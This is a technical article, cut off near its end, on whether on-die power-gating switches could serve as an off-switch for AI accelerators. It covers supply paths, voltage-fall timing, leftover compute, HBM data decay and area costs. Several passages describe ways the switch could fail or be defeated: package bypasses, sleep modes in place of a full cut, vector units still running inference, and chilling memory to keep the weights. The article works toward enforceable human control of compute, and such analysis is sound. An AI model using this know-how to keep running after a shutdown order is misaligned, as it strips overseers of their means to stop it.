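# Power gating as an off-switch for AI chips: how it works and how reliably it could cut the supply

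## How power gating works and the case for using it as an off-switch

Power gating saves energy by disconnecting a block of circuits from its supply voltage while the block is idle. Designers put transistors inside the chip, between the supply wiring and the block, to make or break the connection. These transistors are called power switches, sleep transistors or power gates. A small current, known as leakage, flows through transistors even when they are not switching, and opening a power switch stops most of it. The *Low Power Methodology Manual*, a textbook for chip designers, describes leakage as growing with every generation of manufacturing technology, so that it became a problem for servers and routers as well as for battery-powered devices.

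AI chips, or accelerators, are processors specialised for the arithmetic of large AI models. Researchers and some lawmakers have looked for ways to stop AI systems, or the chips, when an authority decides that they must stop. An off-switch, usually called a "kill switch" in news reports and bills, is any mechanism meant to stop an AI chip on such a decision. Power gating is a natural candidate because it already puts switches that cut the power on the same silicon as the computing circuits. Whether those switches could serve as an off-switch depends a good deal on where they sit in the path of the current and on what stays powered when they open.

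### From the building supply to the chip

A data centre takes in electricity at thousands of volts and lowers the voltage in stages before it reaches the chips. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong et al., 2026) maps these stages. A transformer brings the utility's supply down to about 480 V, and an uninterruptible power supply, which is a bank of batteries with its own converters, covers interruptions. In the rack, power supply units convert alternating current to direct current at around 48 V, and the rack may hold more batteries. On the tray that carries the processors, one converter lowers the voltage to roughly 12 V, and voltage regulators then lower it to about 1 V or less. Separate regulators feed the processor's cores, its memory and its input and output circuits.

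Suppose an accelerator uses 1,000 W, all of it at 0.8 V. Power is voltage times current, so the chip draws 1,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1,250 A. Conversion losses aside, the same 1,000 W needs only about 83 A at 12 V and 21 A at 48 V, which is why engineers keep the voltage high until the current is close to the chip. A real accelerator takes part of its power at other voltages, but the figures are of a realistic size. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) puts present core voltages at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 V and cites projections of 2,000 A or more per processor by 2028.

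The current flows from the regulator through copper planes in the circuit board, many parallel pins in the socket and more planes in the package, the carrier that holds the silicon chip itself (the die). It then enters the die's grid of metal wires. At such currents, even very small resistances matter. In the example chip, every 10 millionths of an ohm in this path lowers the voltage by 12.5 mV and produces about 16 W of heat. Zahner and colleagues describe a shift from regulators beside the processor to regulators directly beneath it, which shortens the path.

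The regulator is also much slower than the logic it feeds. It typically switches about a million times a second, while an accelerator's clock may tick a billion times or more. Designers compensate with several stages of capacitors, which store charge: large, slow ones on the board, smaller and faster ones on the package, and the fastest on the die. This matters for an off-switch because any charge on the circuit's side of a cut keeps powering the circuit for a moment. Turning off the regulator leaves the logic connected to all of these capacitors, whereas opening a power switch on the die leaves the block with only the charge on its own side of the switch.

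The power switches are the last stage. Without power gating, the metal grid would run straight to the transistors that compute, but in a power-gated chip designers divide it in two. The permanent grid stays at the supply voltage as long as the regulator runs. The switched rail, which engineers call the virtual rail, is the supply wiring on the block's side of the power switches, and it loses its voltage when they open. Current can pass from the permanent grid to the switched rail only through these switches. Some designs arrange them in a ring around the block and others in columns inside it. A few put a switch in every logic cell, which takes up a lot of area.

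### What an open switch takes away

Digital logic uses transistors in complementary pairs. In the simplest logic gate, one transistor connects the output wire to the supply and the other connects it to ground, and normally only one of them conducts at a time. To change the output from 0 to 1, the supply has to fill the wire, and the transistor inputs at its far end, with charge. Changing it back drains that charge to ground. The power that this takes is dynamic power, and a standard approximation for it is

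P = α × C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance of the circuit (how much charge it holds per volt), V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency, and α the share of the capacitance that charges in an average clock cycle. Leakage comes on top. It amounts to the supply voltage times the leakage current, and it continues whether or not the circuit is doing any work. It is not a minor item in accelerators: Xue and Huang (2025), in *ReGate*, simulated several generations of chips modelled on Google's TPU accelerators and attributed 30 to 72 per cent of the energy of a busy chip to static power, the part that does not come from switching.

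Stopping the clock sets f to zero and ends nearly all the dynamic power, but the leakage goes on. Removing V ends both.

A power switch can disconnect a block from either the supply or ground. A header switch is a P-channel transistor between the permanent supply and the block's switched rail. When it opens, the voltages inside the block sink towards ground, as the *Low Power Methodology Manual* explains. A footer switch is an N-channel transistor between the block and ground, and when it opens, the voltages inside the block drift up towards the supply. Either way, the logic soon has no voltage difference across it. Some academic designs use both a header and a footer, but two switches in series lower the voltage at the logic and slow it down, which is too great a loss for many practical designs. Opinion differs on which to use. *Dynamic Power Gating*, a page of University of Cambridge lecture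 notes, recommends disconnecting the ground side because an N-channel transistor takes up less area for the same resistance. SALT, a demonstrator chip used as the worked example in the *Low Power Methodology Manual*, has headers for both of its gated blocks, a processor core and a USB controller.

A good power switch has almost no resistance when closed and lets almost no current through when open. Intel advertised both properties for the power gates in its 2008 Nehalem processors. Each gate sat between the regulator's output and one core's supply, so a core could drop to nearly zero power while the others kept running, without any change at the regulator. A circuit diagram shows a power gate as one switch, but the *Low Power Methodology Manual* notes that it is physically a network of many transistors. A network that carried all 1,250 A of the example chip would have to be very large.

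### Isolation, retention and control

A block that loses power can disturb the circuits next to it. Its outputs pass through voltages that are neither a clear 0 nor a clear 1, and a powered logic gate that receives such a voltage may conduct straight from supply to ground through both of its transistors. Isolation cells prevent this by holding each signal that leaves the block at a fixed value while the block is off.

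The block also loses its data. Registers are small circuits that hold the numbers a processor is working on, and ordinary ones keep their contents only while they have power. If a block must later resume from the same point, designers use retention registers, which have a second storage cell on a supply that stays on. *Power Domain States and Gating*, product documentation from the embedded-chip maker Microchip, describes both outcomes. In the retention state, the main supply is off but a low-power secondary supply preserves the registers' contents, and the block resumes with its data restored. In the off state, everything loses power and the data are gone.

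Power gating requires some circuits to stay powered so that they can control and wake the rest of the chip. These circuits form the always-on domain, which includes the isolation cells, the backup supply for any retention registers, and the power controller. The power controller is the circuit or small processor that drives the enable signal, which opens or closes the power switches. It usually runs firmware, which is software stored on the device for its internal controllers. In a typical shutdown, the controller stops the block's clock, saves any data that must survive, activates the isolation cells and then opens the switches. To wake the block, it undoes these steps in roughly the reverse order.

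In ordinary use, power gating turns off parts of a chip when they are idle. Xue and Huang's design can detect idle parts in two ways. Detection circuits can count the cycles in which a part has had no work. Alternatively, the compiler, the program that translates a model into machine instructions, can work out in advance when a part will be idle and insert an instruction to turn it off. With an off-switch, an authority would instead decide when to cut the power, and the chip would probably be busy at the time.

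### The parts of an accelerator

An AI accelerator has five main kinds of block. One of the chips that Xue and Huang model, which resembles Google's TPU v5p, gives an idea of their scale.

The modelled chip has eight matrix units, which multiply large tables of numbers, the main operation in most neural networks. Each unit is a 128 by 128 grid of small multiplying cells through which the data move in step. (Tensor cores do the same job in NVIDIA's graphics processors, or GPUs.) Six vector units handle the remaining arithmetic, such as adding or rescaling long rows of numbers. The chip's 128 MB of on-chip memory keeps the data in current use close to both kinds of unit. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a much larger store, 95 GB here, on separate memory chips beside the processor. It holds the AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Chip-to-chip links connect the accelerator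 to others so that many can work on one model.

The effect of cutting power depends on the part. A matrix unit without power cannot multiply, but the weights remain in HBM. The HBM has its own supply, and its cells gradually lose their contents unless the memory refreshes a portion of them every few microseconds. Xue and Huang therefore turn off much of the circuitry that moves data to and from HBM during idle periods, but let the memory keep refreshing itself. On-chip memory can either sleep at a reduced voltage, which preserves its data, or turn off fully, which erases it. An accelerator whose links have no power may still compute, but it cannot work with other accelerators.

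Xue and Huang keep chip management, control logic, the connection to the host computer and other peripheral circuits powered throughout. Together, these circuits account for roughly two-fifths of static energy in their model. This makes sense in an energy-saving design because the chip needs them for its regular operation, but the designer of an off-switch might choose a different set of circuits to keep powered.

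Their design is also a proposal, which they evaluated in simulation and with prototype logic. They attribute the high static power consumption of current accelerators of this type to a lack of support for power management. Other chips already have such support. NVIDIA describes several levels of power gating in its RTX Blackwell GPUs, which are for gaming, laptops and professional graphics rather than data centres.

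### Other ways to turn a chip down

The RTX Blackwell chips also use three related techniques that are easy to confuse with power gating but differ from it in what stays powered.

Clock gating stops the clock signal to a block. The block keeps its full supply voltage and all its data, and it can restart very quickly. NVIDIA uses clock gating even for pauses so short that engineers would normally count the chip as active.

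Voltage and frequency scaling lowers the supply voltage and clock rate together, so the block keeps computing, but more slowly. By the formula above, lowering the voltage from 0.8 V to 0.6 V and halving the clock rate would cut dynamic power to about 28 per cent of its former level. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, note that GPUs normally have the circuitry for this.

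Rail gating turns off a whole supply rail at the voltage regulator that feeds the chip. Everything on that rail loses power, so any circuit that has to stay on needs a different rail. RTX Blackwell has separate rails for the GPU cores and the memory system, and NVIDIA says this lets the cores turn off in the short gaps between video frames.

| Method | Where the change happens | What stays powered | Data in the block |
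|---|---|---|---|
| Clock gating | Clock wiring on the chip | The whole block, at full voltage | Kept |
| Voltage and frequency scaling | Regulator and clock generator | The whole block, at lower voltage and still computing | Kept |
| Power gating with retention | Power switches on the chip | Retention registers, the always-on domain, the permanent grid | Kept where the design provides for it |
| Full power gating | Power switches on the chip | The always-on domain and the permanent grid | Lost |
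| Rail gating | Voltage regulator, usually on the board | Only circuits on other rails | Lost, unless another rail preserves them |

Unlike rail gating, power gating leaves the full supply voltage on the die, on the supply side of the power switches.

### The case for an off-switch in the chip

The simplest way to stop an AI chip is to unplug it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this as one option for an emergency shutdown of a whole data centre or of particular chips and servers, and suggests that outsiders could check the result through power draw, cameras or inspections. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) agrees that direct physical control of data centres is the most straightforward form of governance. But he argues for also building a switch into the chip, where it would stay wherever the chip went, because chips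 end up in places with little oversight, and thieves and smugglers take them out of reach altogether. Petrie adds that such a switch would be especially valuable if the risk changed quickly, for example if a leading laboratory discovered that a common way of training AI led to dangerous systems.

Petrie's own design leaves the power on and puts thousands of small security circuits on the die, each of which blocks some essential piece of logic unless it has recently received authorisation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, calls Petrie's the most detailed design for a hardware off-switch and says enforcement inside the hardware is still largely theoretical. Nobody appears to have published a test of power gating as an off-switch on an AI accelerator.

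Lawmakers have so far focused on the companies that run AI systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026, would direct the government to require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running and to shut it down. The bill does not specify a method or mention a switch on the chip. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes building any such switch into hardware. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that these switches "create single points of failure" and violate basic principles of cybersecurity.

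Power gating is attractive as an off-switch because no software, however capable or hostile, can run on logic that has no voltage. The switches are inside the die, so a thief cannot remove them the way they could remove a separate component. Chip designers have also used these switches for many years and have established methods for building and controlling them. Power gating is a dependable off-switch only if six premises are all true.

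1. Opening the switches stops a running chip. They would have to cut off enough of it, and soon enough, that no useful computation continues in whatever stays powered.

2. The chip can afford them. Power switches take up area, and when closed they add resistance to the path of the full working current, which is 1,250 A in the example chip.

3. Only the rightful authority controls them. The enable signal must not be open to the chip's user, to an intruder or to an AI model running on the chip, and nobody else should be able to use it to shut down chips that are working lawfully.

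4. Someone holding the chip cannot defeat them. A thief or a hostile government may have the chip in a laboratory for months, with full control over its surroundings and its power supply.

5. They work on demand across many chips. One accelerator matters little by itself; Petrie sets out to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more. An order, or the withdrawal of permission, has to take effect on nearly all of them.

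6. Stopping chips is the right remedy. The danger must be one that ends, or at least shrinks, when these particular chips stop, and the harm from stopping them, including to any hospital or business that relies on the same hardware, must be smaller than the harm it prevents.

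## How fast and how fully an open switch stops a running chip

Opening the power switches on an idle block interrupts little more than leakage current. On a chip at full load, an off-switch would have to interrupt far more current (1,250 A in the example chip) without harming the circuits that stay on. Those circuits must also be unable to continue the work.

### The order of events

In *MAPG* (2012), Jeong, Kahng and colleagues shut down a processor core while it waits for data from memory. They use the usual sequence, which starts with stopping the clock and ends with opening the power switches. Once the switches open, the voltage on the switched rail falls as the core drains the charge left on it.

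Registers take in new values only when the clock ticks, so the computation stops as soon as the clock does, before any switch has opened. Opening the switches makes the stop harder to undo. While the voltage is still on, restarting the clock would resume the computation, but once the supply voltage has collapsed, a clock signal has no effect.

Some processors already have an emergency stop that halts the chip before its power is cut. A datasheet on ManualsOnline describes a signal that protects an overheating system. Once the signal is active, the processor stops all execution and shuts down its clock generators, and circuits outside the chip must then remove its supply voltages. For a similar warning of critical temperature, Intel recommends removing the power within half a second. Both examples cut the power outside the chip, but they show that engineers already plan for stopping a processor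 mid-task.

An off-switch would need some changes to the energy-saving routine. A controller that saves energy can wait for a block to finish, but an off-switch has to act even if the software never reaches a stopping point. It also has to disable automatic waking. In the default mode of Xue and Huang's design, any operation sent to a sleeping unit wakes it, so the shutdown would end as soon as the program needed that unit again. Saving data becomes optional. If the block never needs to resume from the same point, the designer can leave out the retention registers that hold its data. The controller then doesn't have to clamp those registers' clock and reset signals while the logic around them has no power, a requirement Flynn explains in *High Performance State Retention with Power Gating applied to CPU subsystems*.

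### How quickly the voltage falls

If a block goes on drawing a steady current I after its switches open, its voltage falls by ΔV in a time of

t = C × ΔV / I

where C is the capacitance on the switched rail. Take a fall of 0.4 V in the example chip, from 0.8 V to half that. Logic at full clock speed would probably fail well before this point, since designers usually allow the supply to stray by only 5 to 10 per cent, as Zahner and colleagues note. With an assumed 1 µF on the switched rail, the fall takes about 0.3 ns at 1,250 A. The TPU-like chip that Xue and Huang model runs at 1,750 MHz, so this is roughly half a clock cycle.

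Published values suggest 1 µF is about right for the circuits alone. Jeong and colleagues estimate 7.5 nF for a core with 2.9 mm² of logic, or 2.6 nF per square millimetre. At this density, a die of 800 mm², close to the largest that chipmakers can print in one piece, would have about 2 µF. But designers also add capacitors to the die to steady the supply, and the voltage would take longer to fall if these were on the switched side. The table uses the densities that Zahner and colleagues list and assumes an 800 mm² die. The times for added capacitors are upper limits because they are calculated as if the capacitors covered the whole die.

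| What supplies the remaining charge | Total capacitance | Time to fall 0.4 V at 1,250 A |
|---|---|---|
| The circuits alone | About 2 µF | 0.7 ns |
| Capacitors in the die's metal layers | 16–160 µF | 5–51 ns |
| Capacitors in deep trenches in the silicon | 240–1,200 µF | 77–384 ns |
| Board capacitors, with only the regulator off | 10,000 µF (assumed) | 3,200 ns |

The last row is for rail gating, which leaves the board's capacitors connected to the chip. Capacitors of the type designers place next to a regulator range from about 220 µF to 1.5 mF each, so 10 mF would take around fifteen mid-sized ones. With that much capacitance, the voltage still halves in about 3 µs.

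If the clock is stopped before the switches open, the voltage falls more slowly, because only leakage drains the rail. *Practical Power Gating and Dynamic Voltage/Frequency Scaling* (Kosonocky, 2011), a tutorial from the chipmaker AMD, puts leakage at about 40 per cent of a high-performance core's power, depending on the manufacturing process. In the example chip this would be 500 A, and 1 µF of capacitance would last 0.8 ns. Leakage also shrinks as the voltage falls, so the last part of the fall takes much longer. In *Experimental Measurement of a Novel Power Gating Structure*, Kim, Kosonocky and colleagues (2004) waited 50 µs after opening the switches on a test chip so that all the internal voltages could settle. They chose this waiting time and did not measure how long settling took, but logic stops working long before its voltage has settled.

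### Why the switches should open gradually

Every conductor has some inductance, which opposes a change in current. Breaking a current quickly therefore induces a voltage of

V = L × ΔI / Δt

where L is the inductance, ΔI the change in current and Δt the time the change takes. Suppose the path into the die has an inductance of 1 pH. Breaking 1,250 A in 1 ns would then induce 1.25 V, which is more than the supply voltage itself. Spreading the change over 100 ns would reduce this to 12.5 mV.

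The spike appears on the supply side of the switches, where the always-on domain is. Kosonocky warns that opening the switches can disturb the supply much as closing them does. The hazards he lists include upsets to retention registers, memory and neighbouring logic, and damage to the thin insulation inside transistors. For an off-switch, the most important circuit to protect is the power controller, because it has to keep the switches open.

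The inductance of an accelerator's package is hard to determine. Zahner and colleagues list low-inductance capacitors with 30 to 60 pH each, so a few dozen in parallel would come to about 1 pH. Jeong and colleagues estimate 0.8 pH for the package connections of one small core, and a large die has far more connections in parallel. Inductance on the board is much higher. Zahner and colleagues simulated a single regulator and found 1.8 nH when it was directly beneath the processor and 3.4 nH when it was 50 mm away.

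Normal operation may be a better guide to how fast the switches can safely open than any of these inductances. According to Zahner and colleagues, a GPU's current can change by 2,000 A per microsecond or more when it goes from idle to full load. At that rate, a current of 1,250 A would fall to zero in about 0.6 µs. Opening the switches over at least that long should strain the supply little more than everyday changes in load do. Stopping the current in 1 ns would be 625 times as fast.

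Jeong and colleagues open all their switches at once and treat the resulting disturbance as negligible. This is reasonable for their core, because its clock has already stopped and it draws only about 0.7 A on average when active. The example chip draws about 1,700 times as much.

Stopping the clock before the switches open would remove perhaps 750 A of the 1,250 A, but that drop is also sudden. Kim and colleagues had to design one of their comparisons to exclude the noise from stopping clocks. A controller could make the drop more gradual by stopping the clocks of different units one after another.

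If the switches opened in equal groups, nearly all of the cut would come at the end, so the last groups to open should be small. Kosonocky's design target is for the closed switches to lose 1 per cent of the supply voltage, or 8 mV in the example chip. At the same current, the loss would double to 16 mV with half the switches open and reach 80 mV with 90 per cent open. By this rough estimate, the block would still have half its voltage with only 2 per cent of the switches closed.

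The regulator causes a slower problem because it takes about a microsecond to react. If it kept delivering 1,250 A for 1 µs and all of that current went into the 10 mF of board capacitors, the supply voltage would rise by 125 mV, or 16 per cent, which is outside the usual tolerance. A designer could avoid this by signalling the regulator in advance or by reducing the load over several microseconds.

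Such short delays matter little for an off-switch. The modelled TPU-like chip has 131,072 multiplying cells, which together can do at most about 230 million multiplications in a microsecond. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion multiplications to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. The chip could therefore do no more than 3 per cent of the work for one token in an extra microsecond, and could produce only about three tokens in 100 µs.

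### What the remaining circuits can do

How completely the chip stops depends on which blocks have switches. Xue and Huang chose not to gate the control and peripheral circuits, which make up 39.1 to 45.8 per cent of static energy in their model. The matrix units make up 8 to 14 per cent, and the vector units 1.9 to 5.6 per cent.

Power consumption is therefore a poor sign of whether a chip can compute. With static power at 30 to 72 per cent of the total, the ungated circuits alone would still draw roughly 12 to 33 per cent of a busy chip's power. An inspector metering the supply cable would see a substantial reading from a chip that could no longer run an AI model.

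The ungated circuits probably could not do much useful AI work. If they included a small control processor that could do one multiplication per clock cycle, it would be 131,072 times slower than the matrix units and would take about 15 years to do what they do in an hour. The exact ratio depends on the chip, and a designer would have to check that no larger processor was hidden among the peripheral circuits.

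Leaving the vector units on would be a much more serious gap, and an off-switch has to cut them as well as the matrix units. Each of the six vector units handles 1,024 numbers at a time, so together they can do about 5 per cent as many operations per cycle as the matrix units have cells. When a language model writes text for one user, however, the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory and does little arithmetic. The modelled HBM delivers 2,765 GB per second, or about 1.4 trillion two-byte weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, and the vector units can do nearly 11 trillion operations per second, several times what is needed. Xue and Huang note that compilers may already assign such multiplications to the vector units. By this estimate, a chip that had lost only its matrix units could still serve a single user at close to its normal speed, although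 it would be far slower at training or at serving many users at once.

Some circuits inside a gated block stay powered when its switches open. Kosonocky shows a section of an AMD graphics processor in which the always-on cells include the power control logic, the clamps on the outputs and the cells that pass signals through to other blocks. The memory arrays in the section need their own switches, so opening the switches on the logic may leave the memory beside it fully powered.

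### Leakage and sleep modes

An open power switch still lets a little current through. Kim and colleagues found that a full cut-off on their test chip reduced leakage by a factor of 43 at 0.9 V and 23 at 1.5 V. Kosonocky reports a measured reduction of more than 20 times on AMD's Llano processor and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 times possible. Xue and Huang assume in their simulations that gated logic keeps 3 per cent of its leakage, in line with these measurements.

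If the example chip leaked 500 A with its clock stopped, a twentyfold reduction would leave 25 A. Billions of transistors across the block would leak this current to ground as fast as it came in, keeping the switched rail close to zero volts. The block therefore could not compute, even though 25 A would be plenty for a small processor at the right voltage. The remaining leakage would waste energy, but far less than the circuits that designers leave on consume. In Xue and Huang's model, it would be around 1 per cent of the chip's static energy if every gateable part were fully off, against about 40 per cent for the ungated circuits.

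The other mode that Kim and colleagues tested, a sleep mode, lowers the voltage across the block without removing it. The registers keep their data, but leakage falls by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.7. Xue and Huang assume that on-chip memory leaks 25 per cent as much when asleep as when fully on, and 0.2 per cent as much when off. A sleeping block does no work but can continue from where it stopped. If an off-switch's controller chose sleep when the authority had ordered a full cut, the chip would look idle but could resume almost at once.

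### What happens to the data

Ordinary registers and on-chip memory lose their contents after a full power cut, though not always immediately. *We Can Remember It for You Wholesale (2009)*, a study of small radio tags, describes data surviving in unpowered memory for seconds. Heat speeds up the loss, and enough cold can nearly stop it. A very brief interruption may therefore leave some data readable.

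Opening the processor's power switches does not itself erase the model's weights, because they are mostly in HBM, which has its own supply. Like other DRAM, the common type of main memory, HBM must be refreshed to keep its data. If the memory controller puts the HBM into self-refresh before losing power, the memory chips refresh themselves and the weights survive for as long as the HBM's supply stays on. Otherwise, refreshing stops when the controller loses power, and the data begin to decay.

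This decay can take minutes. In *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (2024), Zhang, Madabhushi and colleagues tested it on AMD FPGA accelerator cards in a research cloud. An FPGA is a chip whose logic the user can rearrange, and on these cards that logic includes the memory controller. The researchers filled 4 GB of memory, removed the controller so that refreshing stopped, and later read the memory back. After four minutes, between 30 and 50 per cent of the 32-bit words were still intact. After about 18 minutes, fewer than 1 per cent of the words were intact, but 86 per cent of the bits were still correct and a stored photograph was recognisable.

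A neural network would fare worse than a photograph. If 14 per cent of bits were wrong at random, only about 9 per cent of 16-bit weights would be correct, and the model would almost certainly not work. After only a minute or two without power, the damage might be much smaller. Zhang and colleagues tested DDR4, an ordinary type of server memory, and data in HBM may decay faster because HBM is warm. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory (2026)* gives an average temperature of about 54 °C for idle HBM2 chips, and the time DRAM cells hold their charge falls exponentially as the temperature rises.

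Estimates of how long DRAM keeps its data differ partly because some cells hold data longer than others. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives (2017)* gives milliseconds to seconds, but manufacturers must set the refresh rate for the weakest cells, and most cells last far longer. Cooling the memory makes the data last longer still. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation (2023)* cites an experiment in which a DRAM chip at −50 °C kept 99.9 per cent of its data for minutes without power. Someone who wanted the weights could therefore try to chill the memory before cutting its power.

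### Which kind of "off" an off-switch needs

People may call a chip "off" when it cannot compute, has no power or has lost its data. These conditions can occur separately.

| State of the accelerator | Can it run an AI model? | Does it have power? | Are the weights still in HBM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks stopped | Not until they restart | Yes, everywhere | Yes |
| Switches open on the matrix units only | Yes, at reduced capacity | Yes, in most parts | Yes |
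| Switches open on the matrix and vector units | Not at a useful speed | Yes, in the always-on domain and memory | Yes, while refreshing continues |
| All supplies removed | No | No | No, after seconds to minutes |

An off-switch must stop the chip from computing for as long as the shutdown order is in force. Cutting power to the matrix and vector units is one way to do this, and software running on those units cannot prevent it. The rest of the chip can stay on, and part of it must stay on for the power controller to hold the switches open or close them again later.

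Stopping the chip does not require erasing the data in HBM, and erasing it would do little to keep the chip stopped. At an assumed 50 GB per second, the host could reload all 95 GB in about two seconds. Erasure would also make a mistaken shutdown do more harm to a lawful user, who would lose any work since the last saved copy. There is a stronger case for erasing the data to keep the weights from a thief. Power switches on the processor do not help with that, so a chip designer would have to encrypt the HBM's contents or add a separate way to wipe them.

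## What the switches cost in area, voltage and speed

The resistance of the power switches slightly lowers the voltage that a working block receives, and the lost power becomes heat. Designers can reduce the resistance by adding transistors in parallel, but these take up area on the die. These drawbacks affect the chip's owner throughout lawful use, even if no authority ever orders a shutdown.

### How large the switches have to be

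A current I through a resistance R lowers the voltage by I × R. Suppose the switches in the example chip may lose 10 mV, slightly more than the 1 per cent that Kosonocky aims for. At 1,250 A, their total resistance can then be at most

R = 0.010 V ÷ 1,250 A = 8 µΩ

and they waste 12.5 W, or 1.25 per cent of the chip's power. No single transistor has a resistance anywhere near this low, but a million of them in parallel could have 8 Ω each and carry 1.25 mA each.

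The 10 mV lost in the switches counts towards a limit that also covers losses in the board, the package and the wiring on the die. According to imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, designers allow a loss of 10 per cent between the regulator and the transistors, and find this limit harder to keep with each new generation. In the example chip the allowance would be 80 mV, so the switches would use an eighth of it. Moving the supply wiring to the back of the die, a newer way of building chips, may leave more of the allowance for the switches. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* reports that this reduces voltage drop by up to 30 per cent. If the wiring in the example chip lost 40 mV, the change would free up to 12 mV, although a chipmaker might prefer to use the gain to make the chip faster.

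Designers have to size the switches for the block's heaviest load, because the voltage drop grows in proportion to the current. In *A Programmable Resistive Power Grid for Post-Fabrication Flexibility and Energy Tradeoffs*, Craig, Shakhsheer and colleagues worked with AMD to simulate its Bulldozer processor core running a demanding matrix calculation with different shares of its power switches on. With only about 5 per cent of the switch width on, the voltage on the switched rail was just slightly worse than with all of it on, so the full set must have lost very little voltage. The researchers explain that the core needed such large switches to reach its highest clock speeds. A designer who could accept a slightly slower chip might save a good deal of area.

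### A simulated design for AI chips

Xue and Huang estimated how power switches would affect the area, energy use and speed of a chip like Google's TPU. They designed the control logic in detail and checked on an FPGA that it worked. To estimate area, they laid out the circuits using the design rules and transistor models of a 7 nm manufacturing process. They estimated energy and speed with a simulator of four TPU generations and a projected fifth. The simulator's timings had a correlation above 0.97 with those of real TPUv4 chips, and its estimates of idle power were within 10 per cent of published figures for two older generations. Nobody has manufactured an accelerator with these switches.

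In the layout, the switches made each multiplying cell of a matrix unit 6.36 per cent larger. The effect on the whole chip is much smaller because the matrix units take up only 10.7 per cent of the TPUv4i, Xue and Huang's reference chip for area. The table compares the added area with the energy that ideal power gating of each part could save.

| Part of the chip | Added area, as a share of the chip | Most that ideal gating could save, as a share of the chip's energy |
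|---|---|---|
| Matrix units | 0.68% | 0.8–10.1%, depending on the task |
| Vector units | 0.13% | Up to 4.0% |
| On-chip memory (128 MB) | 2.5% | At least 10.9% for recommendation models |
| HBM controller and connections | Negligible | 5.3% on average, up to 12% |
| Chip-to-chip links | Negligible | 1.3% on average |
| All parts together | 3.3% | |

Gating the on-chip memory accounts for three-quarters of the added area, but an off-switch does not need to cut power to the memory. Switches on the matrix and vector units alone would add about 0.8 per cent.

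Even small percentages matter on the largest accelerators. NVIDIA's Blackwell data-centre GPU consists of two dies with a combined area of more than 1,600 mm² (Tirumala and Wong, 2024, *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*). Each die is already as large as the manufacturing equipment can print, so power switches would have to take space from something else. At Xue and Huang's percentages, the full set of switches would occupy about 53 mm², and those for the matrix and vector units about 13 mm². The second figure could well be too low, because a GPU is organised differently from a TPU and its matrix and vector units may take up a larger share of the die.

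With every part gated, the simulated chips used 8.5 to 32.8 per cent less energy while busy, or 15.5 per cent less on average. The savings were smallest for tasks such as training language models, which keep the matrix units fully occupied, and larger for tasks that leave much of the chip idle. They also depend on how well the switches block leakage, and fell to between 4.6 and 16.4 per cent under the leakiest assumptions Xue and Huang tried.

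The simulated chips slowed by less than 0.5 per cent because working units sometimes had to wait for sleeping ones to wake. This figure does not include any loss of clock speed, because Xue and Huang chose the number of switch transistors to keep the clock speed unchanged. Measurements on Intel processors suggest that this may be hard to achieve in a real product.

### What power gates cost Intel in speed

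A processor runs at a higher voltage than its logic needs, so that the supply stays high enough when the current suddenly rises. The size of this margin, called a guardband, depends on the impedance of the supply path, which combines the path's resistance with its opposition to rapid changes in current. The voltage also has an upper limit, because too high a voltage wears the chip out early. When power gates add impedance, the guardband has to grow, which leaves less of the permitted voltage for raising the clock speed.

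*DarkGates* (Haj Yahya, Kim and colleagues, 2021) simulated this effect for Intel's Skylake processors and found that the power gates roughly doubled the impedance. The paper also notes that low-impedance gates for processor cores can add more than 5 per cent to a chip's area. Gates on this scale would take up more than 80 mm² of a 1,600 mm² accelerator.

Intel used the same Skylake die in laptops and desktops, but in different packages. The laptop package left the power gates in use, since battery life depends on them. The desktop package joined the supply wiring on one side of the gates to the wiring on the other, so current could flow around them. The gates were still on the die but could no longer cut the power, which also matters for tampering. The bypass also let the cores share the capacitors and wiring in the package, so the gains did not come only from removing the switches' resistance.

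Haj Yahya and colleagues compared the two versions on real four-core processors. Bypassing the gates made a standard set of programs run 4.2 to 5.3 per cent faster on average, depending on the power limit and how many cores were busy. The largest gain for a single program was 8.1 per cent, while programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory gained almost nothing. For comparison, the researchers cite a gain of 2.4 per cent from all the changes to the core's internal design between Skylake and the generation before it.

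The bypass also made idle cores leak. In an idle state that leaves the regulator on, the processor used more than three times as much power as it did without the bypass. At the lowest power limit, 35 W, leakage from idle cores took power away from the graphics circuits and slowed them by 2 per cent. To reduce idle power, Intel used a deeper sleep state that turns off the cores' regulator. In two tests of computers that were idle most of the time, this reduced average power by 33 and 68 per cent compared with a bypassed processor that kept its regulator on. A processor with working power gates still used less, mainly because it could turn off one core while another was busy.

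An AI accelerator might lose more or less performance than these processors did, depending on its workload and on how much the switches add to the impedance. When it generates text for a single user, it mostly waits for memory, so a slightly slower clock would matter little. Training keeps the matrix units busy and would slow down more. In an earlier experiment on Intel's Broadwell processors, Haj Yahya and colleagues reduced the guardband by 100 mV and performance rose by 6 to 10 per cent. If the effect is proportional, the 10 mV lost in the example chip's switches would reduce performance by 0.6 to 1 per cent. This estimate is probably too low, because it includes only the steady drop and not the deeper dips when the load changes.

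### Replacing the transistors with mechanical switches

A micro-relay is a tiny mechanical switch that opens a gap between two metal contacts. It lets almost no current through when open, which makes it an appealing alternative to a transistor, but it is hard to make one that carries enough current when closed.

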